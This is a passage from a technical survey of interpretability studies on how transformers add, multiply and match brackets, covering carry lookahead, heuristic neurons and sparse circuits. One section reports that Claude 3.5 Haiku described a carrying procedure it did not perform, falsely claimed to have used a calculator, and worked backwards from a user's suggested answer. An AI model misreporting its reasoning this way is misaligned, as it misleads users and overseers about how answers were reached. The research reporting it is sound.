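Quirke and Barez found the expected pattern. The model had low loss on problems such as 45 + 55, in which a carry passes through a single column that sums to 9, and high, erratic loss on cascades such as 445 + 555, in which it passes through more than one. A second model, with a different random starting point, training procedure and slightly different answer format, had the same weakness. Part of the prediction, however, came from analysing addition itself. Quirke's report had already singled out columns that sum to 9, and the training data already contained extra cascades because they are so rare. Studying the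 model's internals added a reason for the failure and a precise limit on how far a carry could travel.

That limit is in some doubt. A follow-up paper, *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024, revised 2026), describes a shorter lookahead of one column. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) reports a similar lookahead in large language models. For 555 + 446, the shorter rule gives 0901 instead of 1001, because the hundreds column receives no carry when the tens digits add up to 9. The original pseudocode gives 0001.

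The error rate can help decide between the two descriptions. In random sums, a column produces a carry of its own 45% of the time and adds up to 9 in 10% of cases. The two-column rule fails when a column that carries has at least two 9s directly to its left. In a five-digit sum, that column can be the units, the tens or the hundreds, so the failure rate is

$$3 \times 0.45 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 1.35\%.$$

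The one-column rule would fail on about 17% of sums. Quirke and colleagues measured 12,621 errors per million in a one-layer model, or 1.26%. If the test sums were random, this error rate is close to what the original pseudocode would produce and far below what the one-column rule would.

### More hard examples or another layer

An obvious remedy for failures on rare sums is to train on more of them. A cascade that runs from the units through all four other columns occurs in 45 of every million random five-digit sums, so 1.5 million training sums would include about 70. In the 2026 version of their paper, Quirke and colleagues report enriching 60% of the training data with known edge cases. For addition these were cascades, and models that also learned subtraction received extra examples of its rare cases.

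Extra cascades made training faster but did not reduce the one-layer model's loss, as one would expect from the pseudocode. If the heads pass on the same information for two problems with different answers, the model must get one of them wrong, and more examples can only change which one. With enough cascades in the training data, the best entry for the thousands digit of 445 + 555 would change from 0 to 1, and the model would then answer 1999 for 445 + 554.

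Quirke and colleagues also tried four or five heads in the single layer, and they tried spelling out "equals" in place of the equals sign to give the model more steps before its first answer digit. These changes did not reduce the loss either. In a one-layer model, the results of the extra steps can't reach the position where the answer begins. Two layers of two heads each were not enough. The smallest design that greatly reduced the loss had two layers of three heads each, and two models with this design made no errors in a million five-digit sums.

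A second layer helps because its heads can read what the first layer has calculated at earlier positions, so the model can resolve part of a cascade at one position and use the result at a later one. The successful models had both a second layer and data enriched with extra cascades, so these results do not show whether the second layer alone would have been enough.

*Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) independently found the same difference between one-layer and two-layer models, using transformers trained to add three-digit numbers. All six two-layer models reached perfect accuracy, but the one-layer models never did. The models produced all the digits of the answer at once, so the one-layer models' difficulty did not come from having to write the highest digit first. In the two-layer models, the first layer added each pair of digits and separated sums below 10 from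 sums of 10 or more, treating a sum of 9 as a special case. An attention head in the second layer helped decide which columns needed a carry, and the final MLP layer added it.

Kruthoff checked the last step by removing the final MLP layer. When only the middle column carried, accuracy on the first digit of the answer fell to 14%. In the other 86% of cases the digit was exactly one too low, so the model had done everything except add the carry. However, the method these models learned did not extend to longer numbers until Kruthoff included a few longer sums in the training data or trained the models further.

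A single layer can be enough for addition. Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains AdderBoard, a public contest for the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers. Zarechnev (2026), in *MicroAdder*, reports a trained one-layer model with 57 parameters that solved all 10,010 test problems, of which 10,000 were random and ten were deliberately extreme. A model with a two-column lookahead would get about 360 of the random problems wrong. Papailiopoulos notes that among trained models of equal size, one layer does better than two.

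The contest allows entrants to reverse the digits. A model that writes the units first never has to look ahead, because each digit depends only on its own column and the carry from the previous one. Entries may also use training schedules and internal designs that Quirke and colleagues did not try. The failure of their one-layer models is therefore evidence about a particular design that writes the highest digit first, not about all one-layer networks.

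Another entry shows that a transformer can write the highest digit first without tracking carries. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* describes a two-layer model with hand-set weights. It multiplies every digit by its power of ten, keeps a running total, and repeatedly writes the largest digit that fits into what remains. This method handles cascades as easily as other sums, but it must hold an eleven-digit number in a single internal value. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps only about seven digits, so the author used double precision. The author doubts that training could find this solution.

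Multiplication makes carrying harder still, because each column sums many products and the carries can be much larger than one. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes multi-digit multiplication as brittle even in the most advanced language models. It cites earlier work on small transformers in which the error from long carries was the last to settle during training.

### A carry with three values

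The two-layer addition models replace the fixed lookahead with a rule that works over any number of columns. A column on its own can't always tell whether it will pass a carry to the left, but it can report one of three states:

$$ST_n = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } D_n + D'_n \ge 10 \\ U & \text{if } D_n + D'_n = 9 \\ 0 & \text{if } D_n + D'_n \le 8 \end{cases}$$

Here 1 means that the column carries whatever happens to its right, 0 means that it never does, and $U$ means undecided. An undecided column takes its value from its neighbour:

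$$SV_n = \begin{cases} ST_n & \text{if } ST_n \text{ is 0 or 1} \\ SV_{n-1} & \text{if } ST_n = U \end{cases}$$

In the units column a 9 counts as 0, since nothing can arrive from the right. Each answer digit is then

$$A_n = (D_n + D'_n + SV_{n-1}) \bmod 10,$$

with nothing to add in the units column. The extra digit at the front of the answer is the carry out of the highest column.

In 55555 + 44445, the units column has the value 1 and the other four are undecided. The tens take the value 1 from the units, the hundreds take it from the tens, and so on to the highest column, so the first digit of the answer is 1. Each undecided column adds the carry to its 9 and writes 0, which gives 100000. In 55555 + 44444, the units have the value 0, the other columns take that value, and the answer is 099999. In 445 + 555, the tens and hundreds are undecided and take the value 1 from the units. The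 thousands column adds up to 0, so it writes the carried 1 and passes nothing on, and the answer is 1000.

The five-digit model spreads this work over several positions, whereas the one-layer model did nothing useful before the equals sign. After reading the hundreds digit of the second number, the five-digit model works out the state of the hundreds column, and it does the same for the tens one position later. At the units digit, it works out whether the tens column produces a carry. At the equals sign, it combines this with the two highest columns to work out whether the answer starts with 1 or 0.

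Quirke and colleagues reached this account after rejecting two others. They first supposed that the model used the one-layer model's tasks and checked every possible cascade separately, but it did not seem to have enough components at the relevant positions to do this. They then supposed that it stored the full sum of each column, from 0 to 18, but this explanation gave no role to some of the components the model was using.

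Quirke and colleagues found evidence inside the model that it uses the three-state rule. When they plotted the outputs of individual components, the problems often fell into three groups that matched the three states. They also wrote the rule as a Python program, which solved a million problems without an error. This shows that the rule is correct, but evidence that the model uses it has to come from the model itself.

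Activation patching showed that the model's mechanism is less tidy than the formulas. By the time the model writes the hundreds digit, it has already computed the carry out of the tens, but it checks the tens digits again and uses the earlier value only when the two results differ. The tens digits alone determine the carry in about 90% of sums, the exceptions being those in which they add up to 9. Quirke and colleagues suggest that the model learned this quick check early in training and later learned to correct it with the exact value.

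### Testing the repair in 46 models

Quirke and colleagues call a model *known-good* if it meets a demanding standard for trustworthiness. Researchers must understand the model's algorithm and the circuit that carries it out, and must have identified and tested all the edge cases. The model must have no known failures and, as a rule of thumb, should solve a million problems without a mistake.

By the 2026 version, they had trained 46 models that add, subtract or do both, with numbers of 5 to 15 digits. Of these, 29 made fewer than 10 errors per million on each operation they had learned. The models that only add did best. Of the 15 with two layers, 13 met that threshold, and nine of those made no errors. The other two handled the longest numbers and made 199 errors per million at 14 digits and 10 at 15 digits.

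A model that gets a perfect score on a million problems could still have a true error rate of up to about 3.7 per million. The bigger problem with long numbers is that a full cascade through ten columns occurs in fewer than one in two billion random sums, so a million random problems would almost certainly not contain one. Testers have to know that such cases exist and construct them on purpose, which is why the standard requires edge cases to be tested separately.

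Subtraction was less reliable. It has its own version of the cascade, in which a borrow passes through columns where the two digits are equal, as in 33333 − 23338. Two models trained only on six-digit subtraction, with the same design and amount of training but different random starting points, made 2 and 3,889 errors per million. Enough layers and enriched data evidently do not guarantee that training will find the exact rule.

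To train models that both add and subtract, Quirke and colleagues often started from the weights of a finished addition model. One six-digit model started this way, and 80% of its further training problems were subtractions. It reused many of the addition components for subtraction and made no errors in a million problems of either kind. But an 11-digit model that also started from an addition model made 11,066 addition errors per million after training, so a correct circuit does not necessarily survive further training.

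One of the mixed models also used a heuristic to predict the sign of the answer from only the first digit of the problem. A number starting with 8 or 9 is more likely to be the larger of the two. The heuristic is sometimes wrong, and Quirke and colleagues note that it makes a very low loss harder to reach.

### Components that single ablations missed

Quirke and colleagues mapped the circuits by removing one component's contribution at one position at a time and recording which problems the model then got wrong. This method can miss backup components like those in GPT-2 small's name circuit. If either of two heads can deliver a carry, removing only one causes no error, so the method detects neither.

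The five-digit addition model must have used some second-layer attention heads, even though the 2024 map showed none in use and no single removal exposed them. Removing components at the positions before the equals sign damaged several later answer digits, and only second-layer heads can move the first layer's results from one position to another.

For the 2026 version, Quirke and colleagues added a test of whether their maps were sufficient. They kept the mapped components, disrupted all the others and checked whether the model still answered correctly. The mapped components were enough for addition, but not for subtraction in the six-digit and eight-digit mixed models. The maps were missing a set of heads in the last layer that deliver the borrow and can substitute for one another. Restoring a small group of these heads let the models subtract again.

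## Arithmetic in large language models: heuristics, lookup tables and short lookahead

Unlike the small addition models, which were trained only on arithmetic, a general-purpose language model learns to add from whatever sums occur in its training text. It often has to answer in a single pass through its layers, which produces one token. The studies in this section examine single passes of particular models, most of them released in 2024 or earlier. They don't measure what a 2026 system can achieve when it writes out its reasoning or uses a calculator.

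### Many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four openly available models, chiefly Llama 3 8B, which has a single token for each whole number up to 1,000 and so completes "226 − 68 =" in one token. Activation patching showed that a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP layers in the second half of the network produce the answer. This circuit accounted for 96% of the model's performance on arithmetic problems it gets right. It needed only about 200 neurons in each of those later layers, roughly 1.5% of the layer's neurons.

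A neuron is a single unit of an MLP layer that responds to certain inputs and, when active, adds a fixed pattern to the output. Many of the 200 followed simple rules about numbers. One responded to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Other rules concerned a single operand, such as whether the first number was even. Nikankin and colleagues call each rule a heuristic and the collection a "bag of heuristics".

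Several such rules can together produce 158, though none could alone. A rule that the answer lies between 150 and 180 leaves 31 candidates. A rule that the last digit is 8 reduces these to 158, 168 and 178, and a second range, from 140 to 160, leaves only 158. Each active neuron adds a little to the scores of the answers that fit its rule, and the model outputs the number with the highest total.

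An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule that the researchers had defined in advance. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on sums that fitted the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. The other rules that applied to those sums still supported the right answer. In a second test, they switched off the neurons whose rules should apply to each sum, based on the numbers in it. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons with unrelated rules.

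The account is much weaker at explaining errors. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 sums that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more rules applied to the failed sums, although the researchers had first suspected that too few did. The neurons' total support for the correct answer was slightly lower on the failed sums, which explains how an error can happen but not which kinds of sum the model will get wrong. The researchers had also located the circuit using only sums that the model solved, and a circuit found that way can miss much about wrong answers, as GPT-2 small's name circuit did.

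The researchers also looked for an earlier mechanism that the heuristics might have replaced, as the trigonometric rule replaces stored answers in grokking. In Pythia 6.9B, whose developers published copies saved during training, the heuristics accumulated gradually. Switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage from step 23,000 to step 143,000. The model was poor at arithmetic before step 23,000, so the results don't rule out an earlier period of memorising.

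### Two paths to 95

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a more organised division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They approximated the model's MLP layers with 30 million *features*, artificial units that are easier to interpret than neurons, and traced which features influenced the answer to a given prompt. They tested the important links by changing those features in the original model. They report that the tracing gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

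The model adds 36 and 59 by estimating the size of the sum and working out its last digit separately. On one path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. On the other, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95.

The second path is a lookup table for single digits, which is one step in a method that works for many pairs of numbers. The model also uses this table outside explicit sums. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, for example, the model has to predict the year of publication. The year before the first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 is 1995. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active, and when Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the one for adding two 9s, the predicted year changed to 1998.

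This mechanism suggests that a typical mistake would be an answer that is wrong by exactly ten. The last digit only selects among numbers that are ten apart, so the estimate has to be within five of the true sum. If the model estimated 36 + 59 as 89 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85 instead of the correct 95.

### Calculations that the model described but did not perform

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had arrived at 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the computation for this conversation and found the same two paths as before, with no carrying step. In their view, the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process. Using its description to predict its errors would therefore mean analysing a method it did not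 use.

In the same study, the model couldn't solve a problem that required the cosine of 23,423. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had no access to one. Tracing showed no sign of a real calculation and suggested that the model was guessing, though Lindsey and colleagues could not rule out computations that their method misses.

In another version, the user suggested a final answer of 4, and the last step was to multiply the cosine by 5. The model worked backwards and gave the cosine as 0.8, because 0.8 × 5 = 4. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its working to reach the new one. When the task instead required the square root of 0.64, the model computed the root and reached the correct answer whatever the user had suggested. On the harder cosine problem, it fell back on writing plausible working to fit a guess or a hint.

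### One column of lookahead

A model that writes a sum one digit at a time also has to anticipate carries. Baeumel and colleagues tested three openly available models of this kind, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Gemma 2. They trained probes to read the later digits of a three-digit answer from the model's internal values while it was producing the first digit. The probes read the tens digit fairly well but got the units digit right less than 24% of the time. The researchers concluded that the models look only one column ahead.

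They express this as a heuristic for adding $k$ numbers. Let $t$ be the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, and let $c_{\max} = \lfloor 9k/10 \rfloor$ be the largest carry that could reach that column, where the brackets mean rounding down. The heuristic compares

$$\left\lfloor \frac{t}{10} \right\rfloor \quad\text{and}\quad \left\lfloor \frac{t + c_{\max}}{10} \right\rfloor.$$

If the two are equal, their value is the carry; otherwise, the heuristic picks one at random. When adding two numbers, these values differ only when $t = 9$, the case where the one-layer addition model also performed poorly.

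Baeumel and colleagues built sets of 100 sums for each type of carry. The models got the first digit right in these shares of them:

| Type of sum | Example | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Carry from units to tens only | 236 + 125 | 100% | 99% | 96% |
| Carry from tens to hundreds | 252 + 163 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Tens add up to 9, carry from units | 246 + 155 | 77% | 94% | 68% |
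| Tens add up to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 | 71% | 80% | 75% |

Nearly all the errors are in the last two rows, as the heuristic predicts. But a model with no information about the units column would predict a carry equally often in both rows, so its two scores would add up to about 100%. For these models they add up to between 143% and 174%, so the models must have some information about the units column, though too little to be reliable.

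A wrong first digit can also cause errors in later digits. For 246 + 155, a model that starts with 3 instead of 4 tends to continue to 391, which is closer to the correct answer, 401, than 301 is. The error in the second digit depends on the error in the first, though a digit-by-digit comparison with the correct answer would suggest two separate mistakes.

The heuristic fails more often when there are more numbers to add, because larger carries are possible. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the units digits add up to 21, so 2 is carried to the tens. The tens digits add up to 28, and the carry makes 30, so 3 is carried to the hundreds. The hundreds digits add up to 6, and the carry makes 9, so the answer is 901. A model that looks only one column ahead when it produces the first digit uses the 28 but not the carry from the units. With four numbers, that carry could be anything from 0 to 3, so the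 tens could carry either 2 or 3, and the model can only guess whether the answer starts with 8 or 9.

Baeumel and colleagues used this heuristic to predict first-digit accuracy of 97% when adding two numbers, 88% for four and 54% for eleven. The models' accuracy declined similarly, although it fell below the prediction for the longest lists. The 97% figure treats all 19 possible column sums as equally likely. In random sums, a column sum of 9 occurs 10% of the time, so the prediction should be about 95%. Gemma 2 9B reached 98.8%, which again suggests that its lookahead extends a little beyond one column.

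An intervention on Gemma 2 9B showed that the carry into the hundreds digit comes from the model's tens-digit neurons. Baeumel and colleagues ran the model on 347 + 231, where nothing carries, and replaced the activity of these neurons with their activity from sums such as 347 + 482, where the tens carry. The probability that the answer would start with 5 fell by about 50 percentage points, and the probability of 6, which includes the unwanted carry, rose by almost as much.

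Larger models and longer tokens did not remove the limit. Llama 3 writes up to three digits per token, so it produces a three-digit answer in one step, and it had almost no trouble with any of the five types. A six-digit answer takes two tokens, and the difficulty returned at the boundary between them. Llama 3 70B got the thousands digit right in 79% of sums without carries, 67% of those with a carry directly from the hundreds, and 48% of those where the carry came from the tens and passed through a 9.

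Two later studies describe what carry errors look like. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that some models' *close carry errors*, which usually leave most of the answer intact, fit a pattern in which each close carry fails independently with the same probability. If that probability were 5%, a sum with 15 close carries would come out right only 46% of the time ($0.95^{15}$). *The Shape of Addition* (2026) found that in carry errors the wrong digit is one too high or one too low, and the model's internal state lies near the boundary between the wrong digit and the correct one. Other errors were scattered over more distant states, so the models also fail in at least one way unrelated to carries.

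### The missing links in multiplication

Multiplication is harder even for a model that writes the units first. If $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from 0 at the units, each digit of the answer depends on a running sum

$$\hat{c}_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + \left\lfloor \frac{\hat{c}_{k-1}}{10} \right\rfloor,$$

where the last term is the carry and is 0 for the units. The answer digit is the last digit of $\hat{c}_k$. In 8331 × 5015, the units give 1 × 5 = 5. The tens give 3 × 5 + 1 × 1 = 16, so the digit is 6 with 1 to carry. The hundreds give 3 × 5 + 3 × 1 + 1 × 0, plus the carried 1, which makes 19. The answer, 41,779,965, does end in 965. A digit in the middle of the answer depends on many pairs of digits spread across both numbers.

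Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small two-layer transformers from scratch to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers. With ordinary training, a model got less than 1% of the answers completely right, and enlarging it to twelve layers didn't help. It learned the first two digits and the last digit of the answer quickly, and the third digit later, but never the four digits in between. When the researchers changed one digit of the input, the model's scores for these middle digits did not change as they should have, because it had not learned the necessary links between distant positions.

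The researchers found the links by studying a model with the same two-layer design that succeeded. Its training examples at first contained all the written working, and the researchers removed eight tokens of it after each pass through the data until none was left. After this training, called *implicit chain of thought*, the model solved every test problem without writing any steps. In its first layer, attention heads each attended to a pair of digits and stored information about their product at earlier positions in the text. Heads in the second layer then retrieved the products needed for the next answer digit. Probes could read the running sum from this model far more accurately than from the failed one.

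Bai and colleagues used this finding to design a repair. During training, they attached a simple output to two attention heads in the second layer and penalised the model when this output differed from the correct running sum. The training objective became

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}},$$

where the first term is the ordinary error in predicting tokens, the second is the average squared error in the running sums, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. With this extra signal and no written working, a two-layer model reached 99% accuracy. It developed a similar pattern of storing and retrieving products, along with a head that attended to all the relevant digits at once.

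The running sum comes from ordinary long multiplication, so someone could have proposed this training signal without looking inside a model. The internal analysis gave evidence that the failed model lacked the running sum and suggested where to add the signal. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy is specific to this task. They also cite a two-billion-parameter language model that reached 95% after further training on multiplication, so ordinary training does not always fail as badly as it did in their small models.

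*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes the diagnosis, arguing that the distant links come from writing numbers in a single line. When the products of digits are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step depends only on nearby cells, and a model with 321 parameters is enough. The two explanations are compatible for a transformer that reads digits in a row, since it has to learn the distant links whatever their origin. But they imply different fixes, either changing the training signal or changing how the numbers are presented.

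Carries explain only some of the multiplication errors in general-purpose language models. *Close enough?* (2026) found that models are less accurate on products that involve more carries. But in one column of the answer, wrong digits were 12.7 times more likely to differ from the correct digit by an even number than by an odd one. The model evidently often got the digit's parity right when it got the digit itself wrong, as one would expect if it combined several partial rules and one of them failed.

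### Heuristics or an algorithm

Some researchers describe the same kind of arithmetic as an algorithm. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) argues that three language models represent numbers as points on a helix, which combines angles with distance along a line. In one of the models, MLP layers 14 to 18 combine the helices for $a$ and $b$ into one for $a+b$, and layers 19 to 27 turn the combined helix into an answer. This resembles the rule that small networks learn for modular addition. Nikankin and colleagues accept that earlier evidence of such wave-like number features is significant, but regard the features as only part of a more complex mechanism.

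In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found largely separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that treat a three-digit number as one token. When they copied the units neurons' activity from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578, the answer became 573, changing only the last digit. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps changed only the intended digit in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. They conclude that the models don't rely only on heuristics. However, the separation is incomplete, and these test sums contained no carries, which connect one column to the next.

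The same neuron can often be described either as a heuristic or as part of an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues could count a neuron that responds when the units digits are 7 and 1 as a heuristic, because it follows a narrow rule, but it could also be an entry in the lookup table of a digit-by-digit algorithm. The two descriptions can be distinguished when they predict different errors. A model that only adds up the support from many loosely related rules should make errors wherever that support happens to be weak, which will be hard to foresee, whereas the errors of a model that follows a procedure with a definite condition should be concentrated on inputs that don't meet that condition.

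The evidence supports the first prediction for Llama 3 8B when it gives a whole answer in one token, and the second for models that write one digit at a time. The difference may come from how the models split numbers into tokens. Nikankin and colleagues warn that their conclusions might not hold for models that read every digit separately.

Calling something an algorithm also requires evidence that the model uses its steps. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers to find a given digit of a number $N$ written in another base $B$. The textbook formula for digit $D$, counted from 0 on the right, is

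$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B,$$

where "mod" means the remainder after division. The models got 99.83% of new problems right, and probes could read $B^D$ and $N/B^D$ from their internal values at the position of $D$, which made it look as if they followed the formula step by step. Darade and Thorat then replaced what the output positions received from that position with values from another problem. If the models had been passing on $N/B^D$, a different $N$ or $B$ should have changed the answer, but neither ever did. A different $D$ changed the answer to match the other problem 99.84% of the time. The quotient was readable at that position, but the models passed on only which digit the question asked for.

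## Bracket matching: diluted counts and dormant rules

In code and mathematics, every opening bracket needs a closing one, in the right order. A program can check this by adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket. The running total is the *nesting depth*, the number of brackets still open. Researchers have worked out how some transformers get ordinary examples right without keeping this count. A language model that OpenAI trained on Python code uses an average instead, which causes errors when a list is long. Some small classifiers classify familiar strings of brackets correctly but classify unfamiliar ones by their first symbol.

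### A model with few connections

In an ordinary, or *dense*, transformer, nearly all the weights are nonzero. Each neuron connects to thousands of others and usually takes part in many unrelated computations, which makes circuits hard to isolate. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models in which most weights are exactly zero. After each training step they kept only the largest weights in every matrix, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few *channels*, the numbers that make up the residual stream.

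The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of Python. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of components, or circuit, that could still do it with all the others frozen at their average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that was equally good at predicting code. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

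### Nesting depth as an average

One of the tasks is to close a list of numbers. A flat list such as `[5, 3, 11]` ends in one bracket. A nested list such as `[ [5, 3, 11] ]` ends in two, which the model can write as a single token. Gao and colleagues are "reasonably confident" that the model chooses between them in three steps:

1. **Detection.** The vector for an opening bracket activates three channels. An attention head in layer 2 adds these up into one signal, which is high at every opening bracket.
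2. **Averaging.** The same head attends equally to all the tokens so far, so its output is the average of that signal over the whole text. The model stores this average in one channel and uses it as its measure of depth.
3. **Comparison.** A head in layer 4 divides its attention between the text and a fixed "sink" that contributes nothing. When the average is low, the sink takes nearly all the attention and the head stays silent. When the average is high enough, the head becomes active and the model writes two closing brackets.

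If the signal is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 everywhere else, a text with $b$ opening brackets among $n$ tokens has the average

$$m = \frac{b}{n}.$$

The following example uses invented lengths and an invented threshold of 0.07:

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Closing brackets written | Correct number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.050 | 1 | 1 |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.100 | 2 | 2 |
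| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.050 | 1 | 2 |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 26 | 0.077 | 2 | 1 |

The long nested list fails because the extra numbers lower the average without changing the depth. Its average matches that of the short flat list, so no threshold could get both right. In the last row, the head's average includes a bracket from outside the list, because it covers everything that came before.

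Gao and colleagues correctly predicted two errors from the circuit. When they put the comment `# Don't get distracted: [` before a flat list, the model closed the list with two brackets. When they lengthened nested lists, up to about 70 elements, the model began to close them with only one. They call this second failure *context dilution* and specify that it happens in the full model, with nothing removed. The errors closely followed the value of the channel that holds the average.

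In both cases the model falls back on its usual rule, as the one-layer addition model did with long carries. Gao and colleagues do not report a repair. Judging from the circuit, a repair would have to correct the average for text length and make the head ignore brackets outside the list.

### How far the sparse circuit explains other models

A later version of the paper reports that long lists also cause errors in dense models of similar ability, so dilution is not specific to sparse weights. The dense models may still use a different circuit, because any method that spreads the evidence from a few brackets over a growing text would weaken in the same way.

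More direct comparisons have found only partial agreement. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) made the attention in GPT-2 sparse after ordinary training and compared the important heads and connections in the two versions. They overlapped only slightly more than expected by chance. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with *bridges* that translate internal values between them. They changed the channel in the sparse model that records whether a string began with a single or a double quotation mark, then translated the change into the dense model. This made the dense model much more likely to close the string with the other mark. A second, similar experiment had a weaker effect, and they describe the results as preliminary.

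Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability, which is the main obstacle to using them more widely. Current chips work best on solid blocks of numbers, and Gao and colleagues argue that sparse models can never match the efficiency of dense ones. They therefore rule out using the method to explain a whole frontier model. They also have difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

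OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that even small sparse models remain mostly unexplained. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and worked them out by hand, spending about a day on each. Many channels still mix several concepts. Others carry information in the strength of their signal, so an explanation has to cover how active they are as well as when they are active. The depth channel is one of these, and dilution works by changing the strength of its signal.

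Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, measured how many single weights have a simple explanation. They removed one weight at a time from OpenAI's sparse code model, asked a language model to describe the inputs where this changed the predictions, and tested each description on new text. A short description held up for about 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training evidently helps, but most of the sparse model's nonzero weights still have no such description.

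Another objection is that the search for circuits could find circuits for behaviour that the model did not have. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work on short English sentences and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. But in a test where the "right" continuation was "when" after a sentence about a woman and "is" after one about a man, the search found a circuit of about 30 components that did this with over 95% accuracy.

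A second test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person named. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people were of opposite gender. A model can get these right by either of two rules, matching the gender of the first name or choosing the opposite of the second. When both people had the same gender, the full model still chose correctly 81% of the time, so it must have relied mainly on the first rule. Yet many of the 77 successful searches found a circuit that used only the second rule, and these circuits got nearly all the same-gender sentences wrong. Drori had set the removed components to zero and suspects that replacing them with averages, as Gao and colleagues did, might have given more faithful circuits.

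The bracket circuit correctly predicted new errors in the full model, which is stronger evidence for it than a good score on its own task. Drori's circuits fit equally well on the sentences used to find them, but made wrong predictions about other sentences.

### Two rules that fit the same training data

Ambiguous examples can also leave open which rule a model learns. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) deliberately used training data that fit two different rules. They trained small transformers on this data to classify strings of round brackets as valid or invalid.

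For a string of length $n$, let $o(j)$ be the number of opening brackets among the first $j$ symbols and $c(j)$ the number of closing ones. The *counting rule* calls a string valid if the totals are equal:

$$o(n) = c(n).$$

The *nesting rule* also requires that no bracket closes before it has opened:

$$o(n) = c(n) \quad\text{and}\quad o(j) \ge c(j) \ \text{ for every } j \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } n.$$

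Half the training strings satisfied both rules. The other half had unequal totals and so broke both. A model could therefore get every training example right with either rule, and held-out examples of the same kind could not separate them. To tell the rules apart, Li and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 out-of-distribution strings, with equal totals but in an improper order. In the table below, the last column gives the verdict of a cruder rule, which calls a string valid whenever it starts with an opening bracket:

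| String | Kind of data | Counting rule | Nesting rule | First-symbol rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | Familiar | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| `((()` | Familiar | Invalid | Invalid | Valid |
| `))()` | Familiar | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |
| `())(` | Unfamiliar | Valid | Invalid | Valid |
| `)(()` | Unfamiliar | Valid | Invalid | Invalid |

The researchers trained 270 models with one, two or three layers, different numbers of heads and different strengths of weight decay. For each combination, they varied the random starting weights and the order of the data. All the models classified at least 99% of the familiar strings correctly, but their results on the unfamiliar ones varied widely. Sixty-six models classified every unfamiliar string as valid, as the counting rule requires. Another 28 classified at least 90% of the unfamiliar strings as invalid, consistent with the nesting rule,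 but only three of these rejected every one.

Depth had a large influence on which rule a model learned. Of the 66 models that followed the counting rule perfectly, 61 had one layer, and no one-layer model learned nesting. Two-layer models tended towards nesting, while three-layer models varied most. Weight decay made counting more common in models with one or three layers and nesting more common in those with two. Changing only the random starting weights or the data order sometimes shifted, by more than 90 percentage points, the share of unfamiliar strings that a model called invalid.

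Li and colleagues conclude that a model either follows a rule or does not, because the models' judgements form distinct clusters. But only 53% of the models settled near one of the two rules and stayed there for the rest of training. Those that settled on nesting often did so long after they had mastered the familiar strings, as in grokking.

### A rule that affects only unfamiliar strings

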